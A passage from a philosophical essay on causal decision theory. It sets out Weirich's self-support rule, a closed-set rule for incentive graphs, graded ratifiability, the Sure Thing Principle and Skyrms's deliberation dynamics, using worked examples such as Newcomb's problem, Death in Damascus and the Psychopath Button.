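The two buttons yield the same payoff whatever the predictor foresaw, but only pressing the left one is ratifiable. An agent who supposes that she presses the right button is certain that the lever would bring her 1 instead of 0. This incentive to switch isn't futile, because if she switches to the lever, she has no incentive to leave it. Weirich's theory therefore also permits the left button and forbids the right one.

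Whether this counts against the theory depends on what counts as a fault in the agent's choice. Someone who presses the right button knows as she does so that she is passing up a better option, while someone who presses the left button has no such knowledge. Harper's argument for ratifiability already relied on this difference, so anyone who accepted that argument has little reason to object here. Anyone who thinks that only the payoffs and the agent's prior probabilities matter should reject both ratifiability and self-support. Rabinowicz prefers a different property, which he calls retrievability and which respects indifference.

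### Unopposed options

Weirich had already turned the idea of futility into an exact rule in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*. The paper starts from the goal of choosing the option with the best consequences, given the circumstances that go with each choice. The man in Damascus can't attain this goal in either city. But Weirich thinks an option can *satisfy* the goal without attaining it, if pursuing the goal from that option would be futile.

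He restricts what counts as an excuse. In deciding, the goal has priority over the agent's other aims, such as having her life as a whole go well, so those aims cannot justify setting it aside. An objection to pursuing the goal from one option has to come from pursuing the same goal from other options. An agent therefore cannot defend taking one box by pointing out how rich one-boxers are. She would have to show that her incentive to take both boxes eventually leads back to taking one, but it does not.

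The definitions use expected utilities conditional on a choice. A path of weak improvement is a series of options in which each option after the first is at least as good as the one before it, on the supposition that the agent chooses the one before it. In symbols, if b comes directly after a, then EU(b | a) ≥ EU(a | a). Option b *opposes* option a if two conditions hold:

- EU(b | a) > EU(a | a), so that there is an incentive to switch from a to b;
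- there is no path of weak improvement from b back to a.

An option satisfies the goal if no option opposes it. In Death in Damascus, a path of incentives leads from each city to the other, so neither city opposes the other and both satisfy the goal. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes opposes taking one, so taking one box does not satisfy the goal.

Weirich proves that every finite decision problem has an unopposed option. If an option a₂ opposes an option a₁, there is no path from a₂ back to a₁. If a₃ then opposes a₂, there is no path from a₃ to a₂. There is also no path from a₃ to a₁, because adding the step from a₁ to a₂ would make it a path from a₃ to a₂. Any option that opposed a₃ would be better on the supposition of a₃, which is enough to make a path from a₃ to that option, so neither a₁ nor a₂ can oppose a₃. The same reasoning applies to later options, so each step requires a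 new one. A finite problem eventually runs out of new options, and the last one reached is unopposed.

*Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Weirich 1988) presents the rule as a general method for unstable problems. Unlike Harper's rule, it works even when the agent cannot randomise freely. It has a second stage for choosing among the options that survive the first. Weirich again proves that the rule gives an answer in every finite problem.

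A path is a chain of comparisons that all hold at the same time, though the word may suggest a series of changes of mind. Weirich's agents think instantaneously and know every truth that they could work out without further evidence, so an agent can see at once what she would prefer on each supposition, and therefore whether an incentive leads anywhere. Weirich does not assume that the agent knows what she will choose, or that she will choose rationally.

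### Incentives as arrows

One can draw a decision problem as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from a to b whenever the agent has an incentive to switch from a to b. The following reconstruction of Weirich's idea uses such a graph rather than his own definition of a terminating path.

A ratifiable option has no arrow leading out. A path of incentives follows the arrows from one option to the next. A set of options is *closed* if no arrow leads out of it and every member can be reached from every other by following arrows. A ratifiable option therefore forms a closed set by itself. Under the proposed rule, an agent may choose exactly those options that belong to a closed set.

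The idea behind the rule is that if an agent in a closed set follows her incentives away from an option, she can always follow them back to it. If she starts outside every closed set, she can follow her incentives into one, but she can't then follow them back to where she started.

Every finite problem has at least one closed set. For each option x, let R(x) be the set containing x and every option that can be reached from x. Let a be an option for which R(a) has as few members as possible. No arrow leads out of R(a), since anything at the end of such an arrow could also be reached from a. If b is a member of R(a), everything that can be reached from b can also be reached from a, so R(b) is contained in R(a). R(b) cannot have fewer members than R(a), so the two sets are the same, and every member of R(a) can be reached from b. Since this holds for any b in R(a), every member can be reached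 from every other, and R(a) is closed.

The rule therefore permits at least one option in every finite problem, as Weirich's first assumption requires. The same proof, applied only to the options that can be reached from any given option, shows that at least one path from that option leads into a closed set.

The table shows the results for the problems discussed so far, with predictors accurate enough to produce the incentives described earlier.

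| Problem | Arrows | Closed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box → both | {both} |
| Newcomb's problem with two hands | one box → left; one box → right; left ⇄ right | {left, right} |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus ⇄ Aleppo | {Damascus, Aleppo} |
| Matching Pennies | heads ⇄ tails | {heads, tails} |
| Nice Demon | none | {first act}; {second act} |
| Three-option problem | A ⇄ B | {A, B}; {C} |

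In Newcomb's problem, the rule permits only taking both boxes. The extra dollar for using the other hand makes each way of taking both boxes unratifiable, but it no longer changes the verdict, because the two ways still form a closed set that excludes one-boxing. The rule can therefore permit what the man in Damascus does without permitting one-boxing.

In the three-option problem, the rule permits A, B and C. An agent who chooses C has no incentive to switch, so she does nothing wrong, as Spencer's platitude requires. An agent who chooses A has an incentive to choose B, but from B she has an incentive to return to A, and neither option gives her an incentive to choose C. So the rule does not require her to accept 1 when she could expect 9. The same graph fits Egan's smokers, with cigars and cigarettes in place of A and B, so the rule doesn't imply that a cigar smoker should have refrained.

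Schwarz is unsure what to say about problems that have no ratifiable option. He wonders whether the right answer would also justify relaxing the ratifiability requirement in some problems that do have one. If the right answer appeals to futility, it would, because the incentives that lead back and forth between A and B are just as futile when C is available as when it is not.

This also removes one of the abrupt changes in lexical ratificationism. Under that theory, A and B become impermissible as soon as the predictor is accurate enough to make C ratifiable. Under the closed-set rule, the same rise in accuracy makes C permissible, and A and B remain permissible. At 90 per cent there are arrows from C to A and B, so C lies outside the only closed set. At 91 per cent those arrows are gone, and C forms a closed set by itself. At both levels A and B lead only to each other, so together they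 form a closed set.

According to Martin Peterson's review of Weirich's 2010 book *Collective Rationality*, every decision problem has a self-supporting option. Every self-ratifying option is self-supporting, but some self-supporting options are not self-ratifying.

Weirich's chapter *Equilibrium* (1998) treats self-support as only one component of rationality, so A and C can both be self-supporting even though an agent who chooses A expects nine times as much. Weirich calls a strategy *strategically* self-supporting if the agent has no sufficient incentive to switch, though she may have sufficient reasons of other kinds. Because the graph represents only incentives, it can show that an option fails to be self-supporting, but other reasons may still count against an option that passes.

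### Return paths and exits

The closed-set rule is stricter than the 1986 rule. For example, we can change one payoff in the three-option problem so that C yields 11 instead of 0 if the predictor foresaw B.

| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Choose B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 11 | 1 |

There are still arrows in both directions between A and B, but there is now also one from B to C. C is still ratifiable, so it alone forms a closed set. B is also unacceptable under the 1986 rule, because C opposes it. But B does not oppose A, since a path leads from B back to A, and C does not oppose A either, since C yields 0 if the predictor predicted A. So the 1986 rule allows A, which the closed-set rule forbids.

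Under the 1986 rule, an incentive is futile if the agent could follow her incentives back to where she began. The closed-set rule also requires that she have no way of leaving for good. Weirich's later description of futility fits the closed-set rule better, because an agent who goes from A to B and then to C ends up with no incentives left to pursue.

But she ends up with 1 when she could have expected 9. A two-boxer cannot reject the result on that ground alone, because the step from B to C resembles the step from one box to two. In each case, the agent switches for a gain that is certain given what she now supposes she will choose, and then learns that she will receive much less. Still, A seems easier to defend than B. If the agent supposes that she chooses A, C is her worst option, and she reaches it only through B, which both rules reject. So the closed-set rule may rule out A too readily.

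### Paths that never reach a ratifiable option

Weirich also describes an incentive as futile if pursuing it is part of an endless pattern of pursuit. Read literally, this description would let agents disregard too many incentives. Suppose a perfect predictor has foreseen an agent's choice among A, B and D, with these payoffs.

| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
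| Choose B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Choose D | 4 | 5 | 1 |

No option is ratifiable. If the agent supposes that she chooses A, she has incentives to choose B and D. If she supposes that she chooses B, she has an incentive to choose D, and vice versa. Following her incentives from A, B or D therefore never ends. If endless pursuit were enough for futility, A would be self-supporting. But B and D each dominate A, just as staying and travelling both dominate the poison in Damascus.

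So a path must count as terminating when it enters a closed set, even if the agent still has incentives to switch between options in that set. The path from A terminates in {B, D}, and the rule excludes A. The agent gains by leaving A, because B and D each yield more than A whatever the predictor foresaw. This holds even though she never reaches an option she has no incentive to leave. Her incentives between B and D are different, because acting on one only gives her an incentive to switch back.

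The two-handed Newcomb problem depends on the same point. An agent who starts with one box also enters an endless cycle, between her left and right hands. If that cycle made her first incentive futile, the extra dollar would again make one-boxing permissible.

A path may also go on forever without entering a closed set. Suppose an agent may name any whole number and will receive that many units of utility. There is no predictor, so EU(b | a) is the value of b, whatever a is. She always has an incentive to name a larger number and never a smaller one, so a path can run from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on without end. A closed set cannot contain two numbers, because the smaller cannot be reached from the larger, and it cannot consist of one number, because incentives lead from it to larger ones. There is therefore no closed set, and the rule permits none of the agent's options.

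If incentives on such paths counted as futile because following one always leads to another, every number would be self-supporting, even 1. That seems wrong, because someone who names 2 instead of 1 receives the extra unit, whereas a player who switches in Matching Pennies loses the advantage he hoped for. Her incentive is a good reason to switch, even though it does not lead to an option she could be satisfied with.

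Weirich limits his 1986 rule to problems with finitely many options, although he notes that it can also apply to infinitely many if only finitely many are of interest. His later proof that every ideal game has an equilibrium also requires some mild restrictions. If the agent may only name numbers up to a million, the closed-set rule permits only a million. If there is no upper limit, she has no rational choice by the standard of incentives, unless some other consideration makes a number large enough. This limits Weirich's first assumption but gives no reason to prefer ratifiability, since no number is ratifiable either. No number maximises ordinary expected utility, either.

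### Every incentive or only the strongest

So far, every incentive has counted as an arrow, even if the agent had many better alternatives. The next problem shows how much this matters.

| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Choose B | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Choose C | 6 | 6 | 1 |

With a perfect predictor, an agent who supposes A has an incentive of 4 to choose B and 1 to choose C. If she supposes B, she has an incentive of 4 to choose A and 1 to choose C. If she supposes C, she has no incentive to switch. When every incentive counts, A and B each have an arrow to C, and C has no arrows out. The only closed set is {C}, so the rule requires her to choose C, with an expected payoff of 1, although she would expect 5 from either A or B. The 1986 rule gives the same answer because C opposes both A and B.

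Now suppose we draw arrows only for the strongest incentives. From each option, an arrow goes to whichever alternative is best on the supposition that the agent takes that option, or to several alternatives if they tie. The only arrow from A then goes to B, and the only arrow from B goes to A. There are two closed sets, {A, B} and {C}, and the rule permits all three options. The existence proof still works because it doesn't depend on how we choose the arrows.

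One reason to prefer this version is that an agent who supposes A would have no good reason to switch to C. She can see that C is better than A, but also that B is better than C by 3. If she follows any incentive and wants the best consequences, she should follow the one that leads to B. To take a path through C, she would have to notice that C is better than A but overlook B.

Rabinowicz gives a further reason when he argues that the 1986 and 1988 proposals conflict with dominance. The following payoffs show how such a conflict can arise.

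| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Choose D | 0 | 5 | 1 |

B is better than A by 1 whatever the predictor foresaw. But if every incentive counts, a path leads from A to B to D and back to A. All three options then belong to one closed set, so the rule permits A. The 1986 rule does not exclude A either, because no option opposes A and the rule's second stage compares self-conditional expected utilities, which are 1 for every option.

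The path returns from D to A only because, if the predictor foresaw D, A would yield 4 and D would yield 1. But B would then yield 5. If only the strongest incentives count, the arrow from D goes to B instead, and A lies outside the closed set {B, D}.

If the rule counts only the strongest incentives, it never permits an option that another dominates. Suppose b dominates a. Whatever option the agent supposes she chooses, b has a higher expected utility than a, so a is never the best alternative and no arrow leads to it. She also has an incentive to switch from a, so at least one arrow leads out of it. Option a therefore cannot form a closed set by itself, nor can it belong to a larger one, since no arrow reaches it. Rabinowicz proved that one can also avoid the conflict by requiring what he calls moderate stability, a property somewhat stronger than the one Weirich used.

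Counting only the strongest incentives also reduces the disagreement between the closed-set rule and the 1986 rule. If there are no ties, each option has at most one arrow leading out, so a path never divides and cannot have both a way back and an exit. In the earlier problem where C yields 11 if the predictor foresaw B, the strongest incentive from B leads to C, so someone who starts from A ends up at C and cannot return. If we change the 1986 rule so that it too counts only the strongest incentives, it also rejects A.

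However, this version can seem too permissive. Suppose that in the earlier problem with payoffs of 5, 6 and 9, C yields 8 instead of 1 when the predictor foresaw it. An agent who would choose A or B still has an incentive to switch to C, and she would then have no incentive to leave it. She would also expect 8 from C, compared with 5 from A or B. But her strongest incentive at A is still to switch to B, and at B to switch to A, so the rule permits her to choose either of them. The version that counts every incentive permits only C, which seems right.

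So each version gives the better answer for one value of C, but one mistake is easier to repair than the other. If a rule permits A, B and C, a further principle for choosing among the permitted options can select C when it yields 8 and reject it when it yields 1, but no such principle can restore A and B once the rule has excluded them. This favours counting only the strongest incentives. That version requires a best alternative to exist, which is another reason to limit the rule to finite problems. Someone naming a whole number has no strongest incentive, so a graph of strongest incentives would have no arrows and would make 1 look ratifiable.

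Even then, the rule can require a poor option. Suppose C again yields 1 if the predictor foresaw it, but yields 9.01 instead of 6 if the predictor foresaw A or B. The strongest incentive from both A and B now leads to C, which becomes the only permitted option. If C yields 8.99 in those two cases, all three options are permitted. A difference of 0.02 in C's payoff therefore determines whether the agent must accept 1 when she could have expected 5.

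## The size of incentives and the choice among supported options

The closed-set rule depends only on where incentives lead. It never compares the sizes of the incentives to leave an option and to return to it, even in the version that counts only the strongest incentives. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, these two sizes are very different.

An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she would much rather live among psychopaths than die, and she believes that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it does not make her a psychopath. Suppose not pressing is worth 0, and pressing is worth 10 if she is not a psychopath and −100 if she is. Her probability of being a psychopath is 0.95 given that she presses and 0.05 given that she does not.

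| | Imagine pressing | Imagine not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose she presses | 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5 | 0 |
| Suppose she does not press | 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5 | 0 |

She has an incentive of 94.5 not to press if she supposes that she presses, and an incentive of 4.5 to press if she supposes that she doesn't. The two options therefore form one closed set, and the rule permits her to press. Egan thinks that pressing is irrational, and it is hard to disagree. The plain causal formula also recommends pressing whenever she is more than about 95.5 per cent sure that she won't, since the expected utility of pressing is 4.5 − 99x, where x is her probability that she will press.

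Weirich can accept that pressing is irrational for some reason other than a lack of self-support, but he then needs a principle for choosing among self-supporting options. That principle could compare the sizes of the incentives or the options' self-conditional expected utilities.

### Degrees of ratifiability

Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, and David Barnett, in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022), compare the sizes of the incentives. In a choice between a and b, the degree of ratifiability of a is

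R(a, b) = EU(a | a) − EU(b | a),

and the agent should prefer the option with the higher degree. In the Psychopath Button, pressing has a degree of −94.5 and not pressing has a degree of −4.5. Neither option is ratifiable, since both degrees are negative, but not pressing comes much closer, so the agent should not press. Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* uses the same comparison for two options.

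Gallow's argument for it starts from two kinds of evidence that a choice can give, about what the world has already provided and about how much the agent will improve on that. Gallow thinks causal decision theorists are right to disregard the first kind but wrong to disregard the second. Subtracting EU(b | a) from EU(a | a) removes whatever the agent would have received under either option. In Newcomb's problem the million cancels out, so the difference is 1,000 for two-boxing and −1,000 for one-boxing, however accurate the predictor is.

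In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, Death tends to guess Damascus, so he is right with probability 0.9 if the man goes there but only 0.6 if the man goes to Aleppo. If survival is worth 10, Damascus has a degree of 1 − 9 = −8 and Aleppo has a degree of 4 − 6 = −2, so the man should go to Aleppo. The closed-set rule permits both cities, although his chance of surviving is 40 per cent in Aleppo and 10 per cent in Damascus.

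### Three or more options

Barnett applies the comparison to larger problems two options at a time. The agent should prefer a to b if she would prefer a in a choice between just those two. Gallow reports that Barnett recognises that this sometimes makes the agent's preferences cyclic. Gallow's example has three boxes and a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time, with errors split equally between the two wrong predictions.

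| | Predicted: P | Predicted: Q | Predicted: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take P | $0 | $150 | $0 |
| Take Q | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Take R | $50 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who supposes that she takes P expects $15 from it and $10 from Q, so R(P, Q) is 5. If she supposes that she takes Q, she expects $10 from it and $120 from P, so R(Q, P) is −110. P therefore beats Q by 115. By the same calculation, Q beats R by 80 and R beats P by 15.

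Gallow considers circular preferences irrational and avoids them with a method adapted from Nicolaus Tideman's system for counting votes. The agent lists her pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and accepts them in that order, deleting any that would complete a circle with those already accepted. Here she accepts that P is better than Q and that Q is better than R, then deletes her weakest preference, for R over P, so she should take P. The closed-set rule does not help her choose, because her strongest incentives lead from P to R, from R to Q and from Q back to P.

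In the earlier three-option problem, where A and B yield 9 when correctly predicted and C yields 1, R(A, C) is 9 and R(C, A) is 1. Gallow's method therefore ranks A and B above C, even though C is the only ratifiable option. That seems right. But if we again add 20 to every payoff in the column for a prediction of C, the degrees stay the same. By Gallow's method, the agent should still choose A or B and receive 9, although C would now bring her 21. Gallow could reply that the extra 20 comes from the world, since she would receive it whatever she chose if the predictor foresaw C. But an agent who chooses C knows that it is her best option, and her choice is still a mistake according to the theory.

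### Knowingly choosing the best

Spencer objects to graded ratifiability because it conflicts in this way with his platitude about knowingly choosing one's best option. Gallow restates the objection with an example in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* (2024). Amelia must take envelope a or envelope b. If her fairy godfather predicted she would take a, he put $1 in a and nothing in b. If he predicted she would take b, he put $2 in b and nothing in a. She is certain that he predicted correctly.

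Envelope a has a degree of 1 and envelope b has a degree of 2, so under graded ratifiability Amelia must take b. But suppose she firmly intends to take a and knows that she will. Then she knows that a contains $1 and b contains nothing, yet the rule still forbids her to take a.

Gallow accepts that the two conflict, but argues that Spencer and orthodox causal decision theorists have the same problem. In one case, Casey must take envelope c or d. His fairy godmother put $1 in c if she predicted c, or $100 in d if she predicted d, and he is certain she was right. He is 99 per cent sure he will take c, and he does take it. If knowledge does not require certainty, he may know that he will take c, and therefore that c is the better envelope. But the expected utility is 0.99 for c and 1 for d, so the plain causal formula requires him to take d. A rule that Spencer proposed in 2021 also requires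 d, because d has the higher expected utility now and would still have it if he chose d.

Spencer denies that someone can know that one option is better than another if the other has the higher expected utility. Gallow replies by comparing heights. Suppose Grant is six feet tall and Emilia is almost certainly five feet tall, but there is a tiny chance that a growth ray has made her gigantic. Her expected height, the average of her possible heights weighted by their probabilities, can exceed Grant's. Someone can still know that Grant is taller, provided they can know that no growth ray struck Emilia.

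The closed-set rule permits either envelope in both cases, since every option is ratifiable, but it doesn't always agree with Spencer. Suppose Casey's godmother errs once in a thousand predictions and the prize in d is $10,000. If Casey supposes that he takes c, he expects $0.999 from c and $10 from d. Only d is ratifiable, so the rule requires it, even though Casey may know that he will take c and that his godmother was right. Gallow compares such cases to buying insurance that one knows one won't need. Spencer's principle is therefore too strong if knowledge allows a small chance of error.

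Amelia's case is still awkward for graded ratifiability, because the choice it forbids would be best even if she allowed for every error she thinks possible. If she supposes that she takes a, she sees no chance of gaining by switching to b. Gallow can avoid a verdict against her only if she is certain that she will take a. She may then have no probabilities conditional on taking b, in which case b would have no degree of ratifiability.

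### Selecting in two stages

The other way to supplement the closed-set rule is to add the second stage of Weirich's 1986 rule, which chooses the permitted option with the highest self-conditional expected utility. In the Psychopath Button, not pressing has a self-conditional expected utility of 0 and pressing has −94.5, so the agent should not press. In the three-option problem she should choose A or B when C yields 1, and C when it yields 21. But the second stage requires Amelia to take b, so Spencer's objection applies to it too.

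Causal decision theorists have another reason to be wary of the second stage, because self-conditional expected utility equals evidential expected utility. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, since the first stage has already excluded one-boxing. In other problems, the second stage can still favor an option because choosing it is good news. Suppose that Death, who again tends to guess Damascus, leaves a legacy to the man's children whenever he writes "Damascus" in his book, regardless of where the man goes. The man values the legacy at 10, the same as his own survival.

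The legacy does not change the incentives between the cities, because it adds the same amount to both options on either supposition. But going to Damascus now has a self-conditional expected utility of 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 4 + 4 = 8 for Aleppo. The second stage therefore selects Damascus, and he accepts a 0.1 chance of survival instead of 0.4 for the sake of a legacy he cannot affect. A causal decision theorist who ignores the million in Newcomb's problem should ignore the legacy too.

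One could instead compare degrees of ratifiability at the second stage, which would send the man to Aleppo. The two versions also give different answers for Schwarz's black and white boxes. An agent who takes the black box expects $2 and misses out on a million, whereas one who takes the white box expects $1 and misses out on $1,000. Self-conditional expected utility favours the black box by a dollar, while degrees of ratifiability favour the white box by almost a million, which seems the better verdict for someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But in the three-option problem, comparing degrees would again rule out C when it yields 21, so neither second stage gives an attractive answer every time.

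### Two-boxing and the envelope

Choosing among supported options does not help if the first stage has excluded the right one. This may happen in the Frustrater, a problem Spencer and Wells (2019) describe in *Why Take Both Boxes?* An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes together contain $100, which a reliable predictor has distributed to frustrate her.

| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: envelope |
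|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The plain causal formula never recommends the envelope. The boxes always contain $100 between them, so their expected utilities add up to 100, and at least one box has an expected utility of 50 or more. Yet taking the envelope seems sensible, since the agent can expect to get almost nothing by taking either box.

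Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies that this follows only if the agent is neutral about risk. A risk-averse causal decision theorist can prefer a certain $40 to a gamble on a box. Someone who thinks risk aversion is irrational can instead reject the intuition that favours the envelope. The appeal to risk aversion helps the plain formula more than it helps a path rule. If the predictor is perfect and the agent supposes that she takes the envelope, she is certain that each box contains $50, so she has a risk-free incentive to switch.

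If the closed-set rule counts only the strongest incentives, it forbids taking the envelope. The strongest incentives lead from the envelope to the boxes and from each box to the other, so the only closed set is {A, B}. At the second stage, the agent must then choose between two boxes that she expects to be empty. This weakens the earlier case for counting only the strongest incentives, since no further principle can make the envelope permissible again.

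Counting every incentive avoids this result. An agent who supposes she takes box A would rather have the envelope than nothing, so an arrow runs from A to the envelope, and likewise from B. All three options then belong to one closed set, and the second stage selects the envelope. Gallow's method also selects it, because taking the envelope has a degree of −10 against either box, while taking a box has a degree of −40 against the envelope.

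So both rules recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer (2024) combine the two problems to show how hard it is to defend both choices. The following case uses the same elements but is not from their paper. An agent can take Newcomb's opaque box alone, the opaque box and the transparent one containing $1,000, or an envelope. A perfect predictor has filled the opaque box and the envelope as follows.

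| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes | Predicted: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Take envelope | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor foresaw. But the agent has an incentive to switch from one box to both, from both to the envelope, and from the envelope back to one box. If every incentive counts, all three options are in the same closed set, and the second stage selects one-boxing because its self-conditional value is $1,000,000.

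Gallow's method gives the same answer. One-boxing beats the envelope by 1,000,500, the envelope beats two-boxing by 7,500, and two-boxing beats one-boxing by 2,000. The agent deletes the weakest of these preferences and takes one box. Gallow acknowledges that the theory sometimes recommends a dominated option and argues that such an option can be rational in special cases, but a two-boxer is unlikely to think that this is one of them.

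If only the strongest incentives count, the arrow from the envelope leads to two-boxing, and the closed set excludes one-boxing. The agent then takes both boxes at the second stage.

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Frustrater | Mixed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditional expected utility alone | One box | Envelope | One box |
| Gallow's method | Both boxes | Envelope | One box |
| Closed sets, every incentive, then second stage | Both boxes | Envelope | One box |
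| Closed sets, strongest incentives, then second stage | Both boxes | Box A or B | Both boxes |

Only the last rule never recommends one-boxing in these problems, and it avoids this by not recommending the envelope. Spencer and Wells would not give up the envelope to avoid one-boxing. They reject the principle that a causally dominated option is always irrational, and defend two-boxing with a different principle, which connects rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. But for someone who accepts the dominance argument for two-boxing, the mixed problem is a reason to doubt the intuition about the envelope.

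### The Sure Thing Principle

Comparing incentives on different suppositions also has a more general drawback. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow (2024) calls a decision theory *stable* if it ranks every pair of options using only the payoffs and the probability of each state given each option. A stable theory's advice therefore doesn't change as the agent becomes more or less confident about what she will choose. Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle.

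Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, no money will change hands, so taking the bet and declining it are equally good. The principle allows the agent to ignore that possibility and consider only whether the bet is worth taking if the world survives. More exactly, suppose that her choice has no influence on whether E is true, and a and b are equally rational supposing that E is false. Then a is at least as rational as b overall if and only if a is at least as rational as b supposing that E is true. A weaker version applies only if a and b lead to the same outcome whenever E is false.

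The proof for the stronger version makes two assumptions about stable theories:

- For an agent who is neutral about risk, only the values EU(b | a) matter, not the particular payoffs and probabilities that produce them.
- An option is irrational if, for each alternative, there is some number that the option always falls below and the alternative always exceeds.

Gallow then considers a problem with two options and three states. The first state, K₀, has the same probability, say 0.2, whatever the agent chooses. The remaining 0.8 goes to K₁ if she chooses A and to K₂ if she chooses B.

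| | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If K₀ is true, A is better. If K₀ is false, whichever option the agent chooses yields 0 and the other would have yielded 1, so the problem is symmetrical and A and B are equally rational. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall.

The principle also has a consequence that contradicts this. Adding a state that can occur only if the agent chooses A, and in which every option yields the same payoff, shrinks the differences between the values on the supposition of A. Even the weak version implies that adding this state doesn't change the ranking. Gallow shows that the ranking therefore also stays the same when all the values on a single supposition are multiplied by a positive number or increased or decreased by a constant. In the original problem, EU(A | A) is 0.2 and EU(B | A) is 0.8, while EU(A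 | B) is 1 and EU(B | B) is 0. Subtracting 0.2 from the first two values and dividing by 0.6 turns them into 0 and 1. The problem is now symmetrical, so A and B must be equally rational.

The same rescaling makes the two incentives in the Psychopath Button equal. When the values on the supposition of pressing are divided by 21, the incentive of 94.5 falls to 4.5, the same size as the incentive in the other direction. A stable theory that obeys even the weak principle must therefore treat pressing and not pressing as equally rational for a risk-neutral agent. Anyone who uses degrees of ratifiability or self-conditional expected utility to forbid pressing has to give up the weak principle as well.

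The closed-set rule by itself does not depend on such comparisons. Rescaling the values on one supposition preserves their order, so every arrow stays the same. But the rule still violates the Sure Thing Principle. In Gallow's problem an arrow leads from each option to the other, so the rule permits both, although A is better if K₀ is true and neither is better if it is false. Gallow's theorem does not strictly apply to the rule, because it concerns theories that rank options, and permitting both options is not the same as ranking them equally. But the rule still lets the agent choose B when the principle favours A.

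The closed-set rule also violates the weak version. Gallow's proof for that version replaces the second assumption with a stronger one, that an option is rational only if it would still be rational after removing an alternative that is worse than all the others in the way just described. The closed-set rule satisfies this assumption because no arrow leads to such an alternative, so removing it leaves the closed sets unchanged. The plain causal formula does not satisfy it. In Gallow's Three Doors, door P holds $100, door X costs $100, and door Q holds $101 if a perfect predictor predicted X and nothing otherwise. Under the plain formula, an agent who expects to choose X should choose Q, but she should choose P if X were unavailable. The closed-set rule requires P in both cases.

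The violation appears in a problem where options A, B and C each yield 1 in their own state and 0 in the other two. The values of EU(b | a) are as follows:

| | Imagine A | Imagine B | Imagine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose A | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Suppose B | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Suppose C | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

Incentives lead from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, so the rule permits all three. In C's state, A and B both yield 0, so under the weak principle, the agent may compare A and B as though that state were impossible. C would then be worthless and B would be ratifiable. Incentives would lead from A to B and no further, so the rule would forbid A.

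Gallow concludes that anyone who wants a stable theory must give up the principle. A path rule must do so because whether it is futile to leave A for B depends on whether B leads on to C, and this can depend on a state in which A and B yield the same payoff.

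## Paths of deliberation and randomised choice

The closed-set rule does not require an agent to follow its paths. A second kind of path consists of an agent's successive expectations about her own choice. If she notices an incentive to switch options, she may start to expect that she will switch, which changes her beliefs about the prediction and, in turn, her incentives. Each point on this path gives the probability she assigns to choosing each option.

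Weirich leaves out paths of deliberation because the idealised agents in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* gain no new information by calculating an expected utility. Skyrms built a theory for agents who do gain information this way in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*.

### One step of deliberation

One rule that Skyrms describes, Nash dynamics, has the agent repeat five steps:

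1. She works out a probability for each state from the probabilities of her options, using P(K) = Σ P(K | a) × P(a).
2. With these probabilities she calculates the plain causal expected utility of each option.
3. She averages the results, weighting each option by her probability of choosing it. The average is the expected utility of the *status quo*, which is what she expects from the problem while her mind is in its present state.
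4. She finds the *covetability* of each option, Cov(a). This is the amount by which its expected utility exceeds that of the status quo, or 0 if it does not.
5. She raises the probabilities of the options she covets. The new probability of a is

P′(a) = (k × P(a) + Cov(a)) / (k + Σ Cov(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options and k is a positive number. The larger k is, the smaller her steps are. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo 2008), an online simulation of Skyrms's model, uses this rule.

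Suppose the man in Damascus starts 80 per cent sure that he will stay, Death's predictions are right nine times in ten, and k is 1. His expected utility from staying is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26, and from going to Aleppo it is 0.74. The status quo is worth 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356, so going has a covetability of 0.384 and staying has none. His new probability of staying is 0.8 / 1.384, or about 0.578, and he repeats the calculation with that value.

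| Step | Probability of staying | EU of staying | EU of going | Status quo | Covetability of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.356 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.438 | 0.562 | 0.490 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.498 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 0.499 | 0.018 |

The probability keeps falling towards one half, where both cities have an expected utility of 0.5. At that point he covets neither, so his probabilities stop changing.

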